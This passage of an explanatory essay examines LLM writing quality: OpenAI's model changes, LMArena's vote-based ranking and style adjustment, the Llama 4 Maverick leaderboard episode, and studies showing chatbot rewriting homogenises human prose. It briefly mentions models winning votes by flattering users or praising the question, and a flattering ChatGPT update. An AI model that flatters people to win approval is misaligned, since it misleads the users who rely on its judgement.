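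The launch announcements fit this account. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, but it presented GPT-5.2 mainly as a tool for professional work such as spreadsheets, presentations and code. The later announcement did mention better technical writing in one version of the model, but the complaint was based on a different standard, and a model could improve at writing manuals while getting worse at letters.

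A company with limited staff and computing power has a reason to favour code over prose, because tests can supply the reward for code. This is an inference from how training works, and Altman didn't say it.

His remark also leaves the cause open. Prose may have been neglected and failed to improve while other abilities did, or training on reasoning and code may have made it worse, in which case more writing data might have reduced coding ability somewhat. OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet at release, so some of that model's fluency may have come from the scale of its pretraining. The system prompt could matter as well, since OpenAI had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality that same month to make it more conversational. Altman was also answering a complaint and had no blind test to refer to. He could acknowledge that customers were unhappy without knowing how many readers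 would prefer the old model's writing, whether in eulogies or contract summaries.

OpenAI's later release notes describe fixes for known faults in its models' writing. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more measured in tone. In March it reduced needless caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, and then teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was easier to read, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. OpenAI gives no measurements to support these claims.

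There was little outside opinion, but it was favourable. In April 2026 reviewers for the technology newsletter Every found GPT-5.5 better at writing than any OpenAI model they had used since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. That suggests a recovery from GPT-5.2, but it doesn't confirm Altman's hope that later models would write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June, so ordinary users can no longer compare the two models there. Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI trained its newest model to be better at everyday conversation and to answer with charts, buttons and forms where they suit the question, but this doesn't establish whether its prose is better.

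### Ranking models by public vote

Researchers at Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 and later renamed it LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so brand loyalty is unlikely to affect the choice.

LMArena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, as developers do with annotators' comparisons, but gives each score to a whole model instead of a single text. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The chance that model A beats model B is:

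P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. Two models can be several places apart in the ranking even if most visitors would struggle to distinguish their answers. The overall score averages over everything visitors ask for, so a model's good jokes can make up for its bad summaries. Because visitors choose to take part, the ranking can't show whether they resemble the people who will use the model. It also doesn't record what they wanted the text for.

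Long answers with headings and bullet points can win votes by looking thorough. In a 2024 analysis, *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of the Arena team added terms for these features to the model:

P(A beats B) = σ(score A − score B + γ × style difference)

Here the scores are on the ordinary Bradley–Terry scale. The style difference compares the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and each of these features has its own coefficient γ. The fit estimates how much each feature contributes to winning and removes that contribution from the models' scores.

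If A beats B 60% of the time, the gap between them is 0.405 in log-odds, or about 70 points on the Arena's scale. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that 0.405, 0.155 remains. A's lead then shrinks to 27 points, and we would expect A to win 54% of the votes when the answers are equal in style.

Length mattered far more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena later made the adjusted ranking its default. Like Spangher and colleagues' strictest control, the adjustment can remove credit for real merit that comes with length. It also doesn't correct for other ways of pleasing voters, such as praising the question.

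### Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, different from the one it had released for download, had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to optimise for human preference. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. Many of the model's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. When LMArena ranked the released version a few days later, it came 32nd.

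Two versions from the same family landed about thirty places apart on the leaderboard, which suggests that tuning for voters can raise a model's rank a great deal. Meta didn't publish how the two differed, so we can't attribute the gap to emojis or length alone. The gap also doesn't prove that voters were fooled. They may have enjoyed talking to the experimental version for one exchange, much as ChatGPT users liked the flattering update when they first tried it.

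Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favoured large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which result to publish. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates a score even if every variant is equally good. If 27 equally good variants were tested and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would correct this error, but they wouldn't remove any advantage a company had gained by using the private tests to learn what voters like.

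The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open models together received about 30%. When the team trained a model on a mixture in which 70% of the data came from the Arena, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A language model judged that test, so the result shows how much a model can gain by learning the Arena's kind of question, but is weaker evidence about human votes. LMArena disputed the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit models for private testing and that some chose to submit more. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, but the point about selecting the best of many results is arithmetic and doesn't depend on who makes it.

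LMArena remained influential in 2026, and its rankings still differed from those of other tests. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the model took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmark results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models held the top places in LMArena's text ranking. A benchmark with fixed answers and a vote between two replies measure different things, so there is no reason to expect the same model to lead both.

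### Writing outside the chat window

If millions of people draft or polish their writing with the same few models, the models' style should appear in published text. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and political speeches, and published their study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They found that writing style became sharply less varied when ChatGPT arrived, and that heavier use of language models was associated with a further decline in variety, according to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026).

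In another part of the study, the team asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to rewrite thousands of texts by people. Rewriting reduced the variance in the complexity of the writing by 21–50%, the study's most quoted figure, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewrite had nearly the same meaning by an automatic measure.

That range describes text that has gone through a chatbot, and the fall across all writing would be much smaller. If one text in five had been through a model, and rewriting cut the variance of those texts by 30% without changing their average, the variance of all texts would fall by only 6%.

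An earlier version of the study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), shows how much the instruction matters. The table gives the fall in variance when GPT-3.5 followed different instructions, calculated from the variances reported in that version.

| Instruction | Scientific papers | Reddit texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | 22% | 31% |
| Syntax and grammar | 21% | 25% |
| Make more academic | 22% | 18% |
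| Improve clarity | 26% | 39% |
| Improve fluency | 0% | 42% |

The zero is probably a misprint, since the same row reports a statistically significant change. Even the instruction about syntax and grammar made texts noticeably more alike, and a writer who wanted only proofreading might not notice. Software that guessed writers' personal characteristics from their texts was also six percentage points less accurate on average after the rewriting. A friend's condolence note, for example, can keep its meaning after such an edit but sound less like the friend.

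The rewriting tests compare the same texts before and after, so they isolate the models' effect, but not the part due to preference training. Chat models are also shaped by pretraining, which favours common wording, and by imitating demonstrations, and in these tests they all had instructions that encouraged smoother prose. Raychev and colleagues' experiments on stories make preference training a plausible contributor. Measuring its share would require having versions of one model from before and after preference training rewrite the same texts.

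The trend over time is even harder to attribute. ChatGPT's arrival may have coincided with changes in who posts on Reddit or what newspapers cover. People also pick up the models' vocabulary, so text written without one can still show a chatbot's influence. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of content and found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", were becoming more common in everyday conversation.

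Less variety isn't always a loss to the writer, either. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, found that language models had narrowed the gap in vocabulary range between papers by native and non-native English speakers. A researcher writing in a second language may have wanted that, because it gives reviewers less reason to judge the English instead of the work.
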